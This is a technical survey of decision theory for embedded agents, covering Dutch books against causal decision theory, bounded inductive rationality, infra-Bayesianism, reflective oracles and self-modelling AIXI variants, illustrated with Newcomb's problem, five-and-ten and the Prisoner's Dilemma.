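Even an agent that has tried every act may not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently on a given occasion. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, \$1 in the small box and either \$10 or nothing in the big one. On one hypothesis, the contents are already settled, so taking both boxes always pays \$1 more than taking one. On the other, taking one box would pay \$10 and taking both would pay \$1. If the agent takes one box and gets \$10, the first hypothesis implies that taking both would have paid \$11, and no observation can refute this. An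 ordinary conditional bet on taking both boxes would be refunded, because the agent did not take both, but a trader who bet that taking both would have paid \$1 probably loses that bet permanently. Demski suspects that an agent could therefore believe the first hypothesis forever, but has not proved it.

### Bets against an agent with two sets of expectations

Demski objects that a bookmaker can exploit such an agent. With the same boxes, the agent might think it will take one box with probability 0.1. Its counterfactual expectations treat the contents as fixed, so it expects 0.1 × \$10 = \$1 from taking one box and \$2 from taking both. But conditional on taking one box, it expects \$10.

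Before the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent a certificate for 40 cents. If the agent takes one box, the certificate pays the box's contents minus \$1, so the agent gains \$9 if the box is full and owes \$1 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the certificate is void. Because the agent is betting on a future event, it uses its conditional expectations to value the certificate at 0.1 × (\$10 − \$1) = 90 cents, and buys it.

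At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 20 cents. Selling is now part of the act, so the agent evaluates it with its counterfactual expectations:

| Act | Expected from the boxes | Expected from the certificate or its sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, keep the certificate | \$1.00 | \$0.00 | \$1.00 |
| Take one box, sell the certificate | \$1.00 | \$0.20 | \$1.20 |
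| Take both boxes, keep the certificate | \$2.00 | \$0.00 | \$2.00 |
| Take both boxes, sell the certificate | \$2.00 | \$0.20 | \$2.20 |

Whichever boxes it takes, the agent prefers to sell. It has paid 40 cents and got 20 back, so it is certain to lose 20 cents on the bets. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's expectations and probabilities, not what the agent will do.

The same method works for any act a with positive probability. The certificate pays the difference between the act's counterfactual expectation and its real payoff, with the sign chosen so that the payment's conditional expectation is positive. It is worth P(a) times the gap between the counterfactual and conditional expectations before the choice, and nothing during it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one of their scenarios CDT loses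 money on average in a single choice, and another extends this to a sure loss over time.

### Whether the bets are fair

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski (2019) asked which assumptions would turn an earlier sketch of the argument into a theorem. The later version of the argument requires that each relevant act have positive probability, that the bookmaker be able to trade at the moment of choice, and that the bets leave the agent's other beliefs unchanged.

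A defender of CDT can reject the first assumption. An agent that knows its own rule may work out that it will take both boxes. It then assigns one-boxing probability zero and will not pay anything for the certificate. Its two expectations for taking both boxes agree, and the argument does not constrain its counterfactual for one-boxing. Demski accepts this, but replies that realistic agents seldom know their acts with certainty, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that do not follow it. This reply is reasonable for most agents, but it does not cover the case that gave rise to the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent has proved that it will not take one of the available acts.

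If the positive probability comes from forced exploration, the agent is no longer certain to lose money. Suppose it means to take both boxes and sell the certificate, but exploration sometimes makes it take one box and keep the certificate. The certificate then pays \$9 if the predictor foresaw this. When the agent doesn't explore, it sells a certificate that was void anyway. Demski answers that CDT still rates "one box and sell" above "one box and keep", so its advice is bad even if the agent escapes the loss. This conclusion is weaker than the original one, which guaranteed the bookmaker a profit.

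Another objection is that the agent may think further between the two offers and change its expectations. The certificate must then specify whether its terms refer to the earlier or the later expectations. If they refer to the earlier ones, the agent may no longer want to sell, and if they refer to the later ones, it may not want to buy. Demski's bookmaker makes both offers without giving the agent new information, but a program that is still computing its decision can learn just by thinking further. For such agents, Demski expects only that counterfactual and conditional expectations converge over a long series of decisions, provided that the probabilities of the acts do not shrink to zero.

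Spohn's worry about bets on one's own acts applies here too, because a certificate that pays only if the agent takes one box could give the agent a reason to take one box. Demski answers that the stakes can be made too small to matter and that the certificate is worth nothing to the agent during the choice, but concedes that this is not fully convincing and that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence. Small stakes do seem to be enough unless the agent values two acts almost equally.

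The argument requires only that counterfactuals and conditional probabilities agree about acts the agent might really take. It does not favour computing counterfactuals from conditional probabilities, which would bring back Troll Bridge. But agreement is still a strong requirement in Evidential Blackmail, where an agent that meets it pays once the demand arrives, just as EDT does. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which calls the case XOR Blackmail, leaves it to updateless choice. An agent that chose its policy before any demand arrived would refuse, because a policy of paying loses \$100.2 million on average and a policy of refusing loses \$0.6 million.

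## Learning rules that need no estimate for untaken actions

An agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take can stay wrong because its observations may never correct them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory that instead judges an agent only by the rewards it receives. The paper motivates this theory partly with a problem in which no agent can both know the value of every option and take the best one.

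In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option a₀ is worth 1/2. Option a₁ is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic, logically omniscient agent always takes the option with the higher value. If it takes a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, and if it takes a₁, then a₁ is worth 0. Either way, it has taken the option with the lower value, so no such agent exists.

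In the five-and-ten problem, an omniscient agent has no definite value for the act it does not take, but here the problem supplies that value, and the contradiction follows from it. No program can ever get the 1, because a program that takes a₁ always gets 0. A program that always takes a₀ gets 1/2 every time, the most any program can get. Its choice looks wrong only when compared with what a₁ "would have" yielded.

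Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the example is extreme and say they chose it for its simplicity. But they point out that games between rational agents have the same features, since each player reasons about what the other will do and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

### Promises and tests

Their theory is about an agent that faces a new decision problem in each round t and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of later rounds. The theory does not define any reward for the options the agent passes up.

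In each round the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
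- It has good grounds for every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking the options it recommended, and the tests must have gone badly.

To make the second condition exact, let M be the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

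$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

and this must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. One test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent can never stop testing a hypothesis that goes on promising more.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. Taking a₀ gives exactly that reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least 1/2. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward is also at least 1/2 in the long run. Taking a₁ gives 0, so the agent must take a₀ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. It must still test the hypothesis that a₁ gives 1, but each test lowers that hypothesis's record by 1, so the tests can become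 very rare.

The same argument works for the five-and-ten problem, with payoffs of 1 for the 10 and 0.5 for the 5. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 passes every test, so the agent ends up nearly always taking the 10. In Garrabrant's counterexample, a rich trader kept an agent away from the 10 by betting that it would pay badly. A hypothesis can't do this, because only a high promise forces the agent to run a test.

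### Betting on digits of π

The theory also covers options whose payoffs are too hard to compute. Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment xₜ, or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should compute the digit, which soon becomes impractical. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, it should take the bet when xₜ is below 1/2 and the sure payment when xₜ is above 1/2.

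The ban on overestimating does not achieve this alone, because an agent could always take the bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. If we add a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ, that promise always holds, so the agent must eventually estimate at least xₜ and earn that much on average. It could still do so by always taking the sure payment.

Other hypotheses recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in tests, so such a hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. With promises ever closer to 1/2, the agent's estimate must in the limit be at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ, and its average reward has to match. For example, if xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average 0.55. Always taking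 the bet yields 0.5 and always taking the sure payment yields 0.45, so the agent has to take the bet when xₜ is 0.3 and the sure payment when xₜ is 0.6.

Without promises, an agent that follows whichever strategy has earned the most in tests can be misled by an unlucky test schedule, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. The lists alternate between {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. One strategy takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first strategy only on the low lists and the second only on the high lists, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent follows the worse strategy. Promises prevent this because the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised in that same round, and a hypothesis that promises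 the largest number on the list keeps its promise on every list.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money.

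Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, such as 1/(n·i²) for the i-th hypothesis on the list in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound, so even one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test. But the combined allowance of all hypotheses in each round shrinks towards zero. The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance so far, so its average overestimate also tends to zero.

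In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose the hypothesis that promises 1/2 for a₀ is first on the list. From the second round on, it can always bid 1/2, so every round in which the agent takes a₁ adds at least 1/2 to the total overestimate. The allowances total about 24 over the first million rounds, and the agent therefore takes a₁ fewer than 50 times in that period.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Without the extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never do what the hypothesis recommended and so could never test it. Lloyd's argument about predicting deciders also relies on predicting a choice and then contradicting it.

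### Guaranteed rewards

Suppose that in every round some option yields a reward of at least Lₜ if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. The option must actually yield at least Lₜ, but the agent does not need to prove that it will. Modal UDT, by contrast, may fall back on a default action when it finds no proof.

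The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is perfect, since taking one box then always pays a million. An agent that can always receive a fixed sum for declining a bookmaker's bets also earns at least that sum on average. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents, though they need no conditional probabilities, generally make the same choices as EDT in such cases.

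A similar theorem covers payoffs that vary unpredictably. Suppose an efficient program can compute an option's expected payoff μₜ. Suppose also that the payoffs look random in the rounds when the agent takes the option, meaning that no program with as much computing time as the agent can pick out in advance an infinite set of those rounds in which the average payoff differs from the average of μₜ. Then the agent's average reward is at least the average of μₜ.

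Like the theorems about logical inductors, these results hold only in the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular round. The theory also doesn't solve the problem of irreversible traps. An agent that must keep testing options predicted to do better will repeatedly try a disastrous one if some hypothesis keeps recommending it, and the model ignores the harm to later rounds.

### Tests that a predictor can or cannot foresee

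When the agent tests an option, it learns the reward for taking that option as a test. If a predictor is involved, the reward for taking the option habitually may be different. The theorem about guaranteed rewards allows for this difference because it requires the option to give a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, including in tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not discuss Garrabrant's example, in which an agent chooses between the 5 and the 10 and gets a bonus if it was expected to take the 5, but their criterion applies to it. If the predictor can foresee every choice, including tests, taking the 5 always yields a reward of about 105 thousandths, and taking the 10 always yields about 10 thousandths. A hypothesis that recommends the 5 and promises 104 thousandths passes every test, so the agent learns to take the 5.

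Suppose the predictor cannot foresee the agent's tests, and the agent usually takes the 10. When the agent tests the 5, the predictor still expects it to take the 10, so the agent gets only about 5. Any hypothesis that predicts more than 10 from taking the 5 therefore does badly, and the agent may settle for the 10 forever without violating the criterion.

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent compares promised rewards with actual rewards, which works just as well when a test is predictable. This gives it an advantage over Garrabrant's exploring agent, which needed exploration that its own inductor could not foresee.

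In Newcomb's problem, an imperfect predictor can mislead the agent even if the predictor is right in nearly every round. If the agent nearly always takes both boxes, a predictor that always expects this is almost always right, but whenever the agent tests taking only one box, it finds that box empty. The theorem about random payoffs would apply if the box were full in 90 per cent of the rounds in which the agent took only that box, with no pattern the agent could detect.

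In games, the other player's action determines the result of a test. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible in a game. One example is two of their agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can therefore guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 1 on average, some pair of agents that meet the criterion comes arbitrarily close to that mixture. So two such agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the current round.

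In the proof, the players share a source of randomness. In most rounds, both cooperate and neither tests anything. Occasionally, the shared source assigns one player an action to test and the other the response that harms the tester most. Suppose each player's estimate is 1.9. A hypothesis that recommends defecting must predict a reward above 1.9 to force a test, but the test happens only when the opponent also defects, so the reward is 1. The hypothesis falls short of its prediction by more than 0.9 every time. Neither player ever tests defection in an ordinary round, when the reward would be 3.

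The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can last, but not that the agents are likely to reach it. The theorem also allows a pair to cooperate in 1 per cent of rounds and defect in the rest, for an average reward of 1.01 each. The construction also depends on the opponent knowing when a test is happening. The imitator in Garrabrant's example could not foresee exploration, so surprise defections earned high rewards and the agent learned to defect.

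### Why not minimise regret

Many learning algorithms try to minimise regret, the difference between the rewards an agent received and those it would have received by following some other strategy. Calculating regret therefore requires the counterfactual payoffs that Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round. If it takes a₀, it receives 1/2 when a₁ would have given it 1, and if it takes a₁, it receives 0 when a₀ would have given it 1/2.

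An agent with a private source of randomness can make its average regret go to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents usually have such a source, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which low regret means low reward. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2 and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4, with a regret of 1/4 because the second would have paid 1, while one that always takes the second has no regret but gets only 1/4.

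### Planning for the worst case

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent keeps testing promises of high reward until the tests discredit them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (known on the forums as Diffractor) developed infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent instead chooses the policy with the best worst case. Kosoy gives one reason for this theory in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. None of them can therefore fully describe a world that contains the agent.

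An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only some property of the world, as Diffractor and Vanessa explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. For example, it may specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits open. The hypothesis is a set of possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. The agent imagines that an adversary called Murphy sees its policy and picks the environment in the set that is worst for the agent. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least what it planned for.

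The agent also needs a way to learn from observations without abandoning a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best, since it helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. Before the toss, the agent's expected rewards then depend on what it would say on seeing heads:

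| What it says on seeing heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" either way. But if the agent sees heads and then ignores what it would have earned on tails, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering what its plan would have earned on tails, which adds 0.5 to its expected reward in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. It therefore still prefers "tails". For a similar reason, it pays in counterfactual mugging even after it sees that it has lost the toss.

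### An infinite reward for proving a prediction wrong

The environments in these sets respond to what the agent does, whereas a predictor responds to its policy. Diffractor and Vanessa bridge this gap with what they call the Nirvana trick. They make a separate environment for each possible prediction and add a rule that an agent whose act contradicts the prediction enters Nirvana, a state of infinite reward. In Newcomb's problem, this gives:

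| Act | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | ∞ | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one with a false prediction, which would give the agent infinite reward. The agent therefore takes one box. Without the infinite reward, the worst case would be \$0 for taking one box and \$1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

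The Nirvana trick resembles the chicken rule, especially the form built into modal UDT. In both, a prediction that the agent won't take an action makes that action look attractive. But the chicken rule responds to a proof about the agent's real choice, while the Nirvana trick adds to imagined environments a reward that the agent never expects to collect.

One version of the theory uses the highest ordinary payoff, 1, instead of infinity. The agent can then defy predictions that are merely confident, as a variant of the cosmic ray problem shows. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a cosmic ray caused it. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that it goes left undamaged with probability 0.999 and goes right because of a ray with probability 0.001. To evaluate an act, it counts all the probability that contradicts the act as worth 1:

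- Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006.
- Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

The agent goes right, which is the better choice, but only because it was nearly certain it wouldn't. By the same reasoning, it might launch nuclear weapons because it was nearly certain it wouldn't.

The remedy is to give the agent two distributions, one for each act it might intend, and let it consider the worse one. The second distribution says that the agent goes right undamaged with probability 0.999 and goes left because of a ray with probability 0.001. Going right is now worth at least 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, and going left is still worth only 0.4006, so the agent goes right. This works only if whoever sets up the problem includes a reasonable distribution for each act.

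The infinite reward also fails if a false prediction keeps the agent from ever reaching the situation that would refute it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Murphy can pick an environment that wrongly predicts that the agent would take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and can't contradict the prediction. If the predictor has even a small chance of error, the agent sometimes sees a full box and can contradict the prediction, so the infinite reward works again. For a perfect predictor, one can treat the chance of error as infinitely small, or let the hypothesis depend directly on the agent's policy.

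Randomising also causes a problem, because an agent that tossed a coin would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction, and so would have infinite expected reward in every environment. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies and treat a random number generator, which a predictor might be able to read, as part of the environment.

Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes, but the solutions start from a set of environments that already describes the predictor correctly. An agent that begins with a broad range of hypotheses would have to discover that description, so Kosoy's statement is too strong as a claim about learning. Troll Bridge also remains unsettled, because an infra-Bayesian agent need not give probability 1 to what it can prove, which makes it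 unclear how to pose the problem to it.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working program of this kind for simple repeated choices. They first gave it a single probability distribution instead of a set, and in four tests with two slot machines it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner, as the theory predicts.

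In the next experiment, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset each machine's chance of paying 1 every round, to between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4 per round. In the worst case, it earned 0.3 per round less than the better machine would have paid, compared with 0.5 less for an agent that always played the first. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some played the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have played the second, so the experiment is a weak test of the two approaches.

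Their version of Newcomb's problem has \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box pays 10α on average and taking both pays 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at every accuracy they tried, but they gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It calculated the value of each policy directly, without the Nirvana trick. EDT makes the same choice, so the experiment is better evidence that the program works than that the agent's theory has an advantage over others.

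The last experiment tests caution. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability. The table shows the results for agents that always take the option they currently rate highest, with regret measured against the best policy for the actual world:

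| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian with the right prior, because it kept avoiding a machine that was usually harmless.

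## Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

An infra-Bayesian agent can handle a world too complicated for it to describe fully, because its hypotheses can leave parts of that world unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs at least one hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly. If the agent is part of the world, that hypothesis must also predict the agent's own actions. But the agent chooses its actions using its beliefs, including this prediction, and if it acts differently than predicted, the hypothesis is false.

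*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails, but then the first should have predicted that and played tails too. No pair of definite choices fits both players' predictions. Giving the players a halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs that don't call an oracle, and the players now do.

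### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device O that answers questions about programs which may themselves call O. A question consists of a program M that returns 0 or 1 and a number p, and it asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. O must satisfy two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.

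If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random. This exception is what makes the device possible. Consider a program that asks what it will do and does the opposite:

```
M():
    return 1 − O(M, 0.5)
```

M returns the opposite of O's answer, so O would be wrong if it always answered 1 or always answered 0. But if O answers 1 half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the threshold in the question, and O is allowed to answer at random. If the threshold were 0.3, O would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such questions at once. A logical inductor, which a computer can run, treats a defiant program similarly, by keeping the probability it assigns close to the threshold.

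Fallenstein and colleagues then build an agent that follows CDT. For the 5 and the 10, scale the utilities to 0.5 and 1, and let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{take the 10}) - u(\text{take the 5}) + 1}{2} = 0.75.$$

The agent asks the reflective oracle O whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 0.5. The answer is 1, so the agent takes the 10. If the world contains other agents of this kind, they and E can call each other without an endless regress. When these agents play a game, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, O has to answer each player's question at random, so each plays heads half the time. When a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles lead to different ones.

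The oracle solves the problem of consistent prediction, but it doesn't specify what would happen if the agent acted differently. As in any version of CDT, the designer has to supply a function from acts to outcomes, and two copies of the agent defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Versions of AIXI that model themselves

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers only environments that a program can describe. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses exclude environments that contain another AIXI. In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to widen the set of hypotheses to include such environments. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to every computable game. Some of the resulting strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even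 if the players don't know which game they are in. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it may never be able to determine how close its approximation is.

These agents still treat their own choices as separate from the world they are learning about. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy. At each step it takes the act that looks best if it behaves afterwards as its self-model predicts. The agent gradually learns that it chooses this way at every step, so looking one step ahead eventually amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three. Under some further assumptions, it comes to act like AIXI. But because it keeps the two sets of hypotheses apart, its own acts never give it evidence about its environment.

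Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, merge the two sets. Their agent's hypotheses are about "universes". A universe λ gives a probability to every possible history of the agent's acts and percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent observes, including its reward. The agent's overall prediction ρ is an average over universes, weighted by its confidence w in each. After a history h and an act a, it changes the weights to

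$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

After acting, the agent gives more weight to universes that predicted its act, and it uses the new weights to predict the next percept. When planning, it evaluates each act by predicting what it would observe if it had just seen itself perform that act, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. This method follows evidential decision theory (EDT), whereas a version based on causal decision theory would update the weights only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues prefer EDT because it allows more cooperation, and because present AI models also learn conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

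### Cooperation between twins

In the main example, two identical agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each agent cares only about the current round, and neither knows that they are identical. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same pool.

Defecting against an independent opponent yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, but defecting against a copy yields a payoff 1 lower. An agent therefore cooperates when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

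Two identical deterministic agents always make the same move, and this is evidence that they are copies. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects for the first k rounds if its opponent does too. A history of k mutual defections has probability mₖ if the players are copies and mₖ² if they are independent, so after such a history

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

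Suppose α is 0.3, m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is 0.4. The probability of a copy is 0.3 at the start, 0.46 after one round and 0.52 after two. The agents defect twice and cooperate from then on. But the pool includes a policy that always defects, so mₖ never reaches zero. If mₖ never falls below 0.25, agents with α of 0.2 or less defect forever.

Whether the twins cooperate thus depends on the prior as well as on EDT. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a high α, since the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also show that an agent that doesn't treat its acts as evidence can learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. Such an agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other's, and a high initial weight on that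 hypothesis is harder to justify.

### The convergence theorem and its condition

The agents' predictions can become accurate only if their hypotheses have a grain of truth. If ν is the true universe, this means that there is a constant C > 0 such that

$$\rho(h) \ge C\,\nu(h) \quad\text{for every finite history } h.$$

It is enough for ν to be one of the hypotheses and have positive weight. The agent's predictions of both its percepts and its acts then converge to the truth with probability 1. If the true universe has an initial weight of 0.001, the expected total prediction error over all time is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. (The measure of error is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities.)

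Meulemans and colleagues apply this to infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own payoffs. They define an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium by two requirements:

- Each player's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about universes.
- Each player's beliefs about the course of play are within ε of the truth, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event.

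They prove that if every player's hypotheses have a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability, then for any ε > 0 there is a time after which the players are in such an equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − ε. Permanent cooperation between the twins and permanent defection by twins with a low α are both examples of this equilibrium.

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its hypotheses. If that policy is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses, adding it changes the agent's predictions and so may change its policy to another one that is missing. The list has to contain the policies of the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a list with reflective oracles, and another with their own device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about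 the prediction ρ, an average over programs that may consult the same device.

Neither device is computable, and each has drawbacks of its own. A reflective oracle may assign an arbitrary output to a program that never halts, whereas the inductor leaves such programs out of its predictions. But all agents that use the inductor must share a prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

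### The value of an act the agent never takes

If ρ gives an act probability zero, the formula for updating on that act divides by zero. Meulemans and colleagues rule this out by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means ρ gives every possible history positive probability. Including a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

The value of a very unlikely act then depends on the few universes that allow it. This works well for the twins, since an agent doesn't have to defect to find out what would happen. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, it gives defection a tiny probability, but it still expects that if it defected, a copy would too. This is because the copy and independence hypotheses draw on the same pool of policies, so a surprising act does not favor one over the other.

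The five-and-ten problem shows how the same method can fail. Suppose an agent that chooses every day starts with three universes, in all of which the 5 pays 5:

| Weight | What the agent does each day | What the 10 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Takes the 5 | Never comes up |
| 0.009 | Chooses at random | 0 |
| 0.001 | Chooses at random | 10 |

If the agent conditions on taking the 10, only the last two universes remain, and the second is nine times as likely as the third. The expected payoff of taking the 10 is therefore 1, so an agent that cares only about the current day takes the 5. Taking the 10 would have paid 10, but a universe describes only what happens, and the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, as in the first universe. The agent's hypotheses therefore have a grain of truth and its predictions are excellent, yet it takes the 5 forever because its experience never changes the nine-to-one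 ratio.

An agent that cares enough about the future would try the 10 once. It would have a one-in-ten chance of being able to collect 10 every day afterward, so its expected later payoff would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 a day instead of 5. But if taking the 10 even once in the second universe also reduced every later payoff to zero, the expected later payoff would be only 1 a day, and even the most patient agent would take the 5. AIXI can be trapped in the same way by a belief that departing from its usual routine leads to hell.

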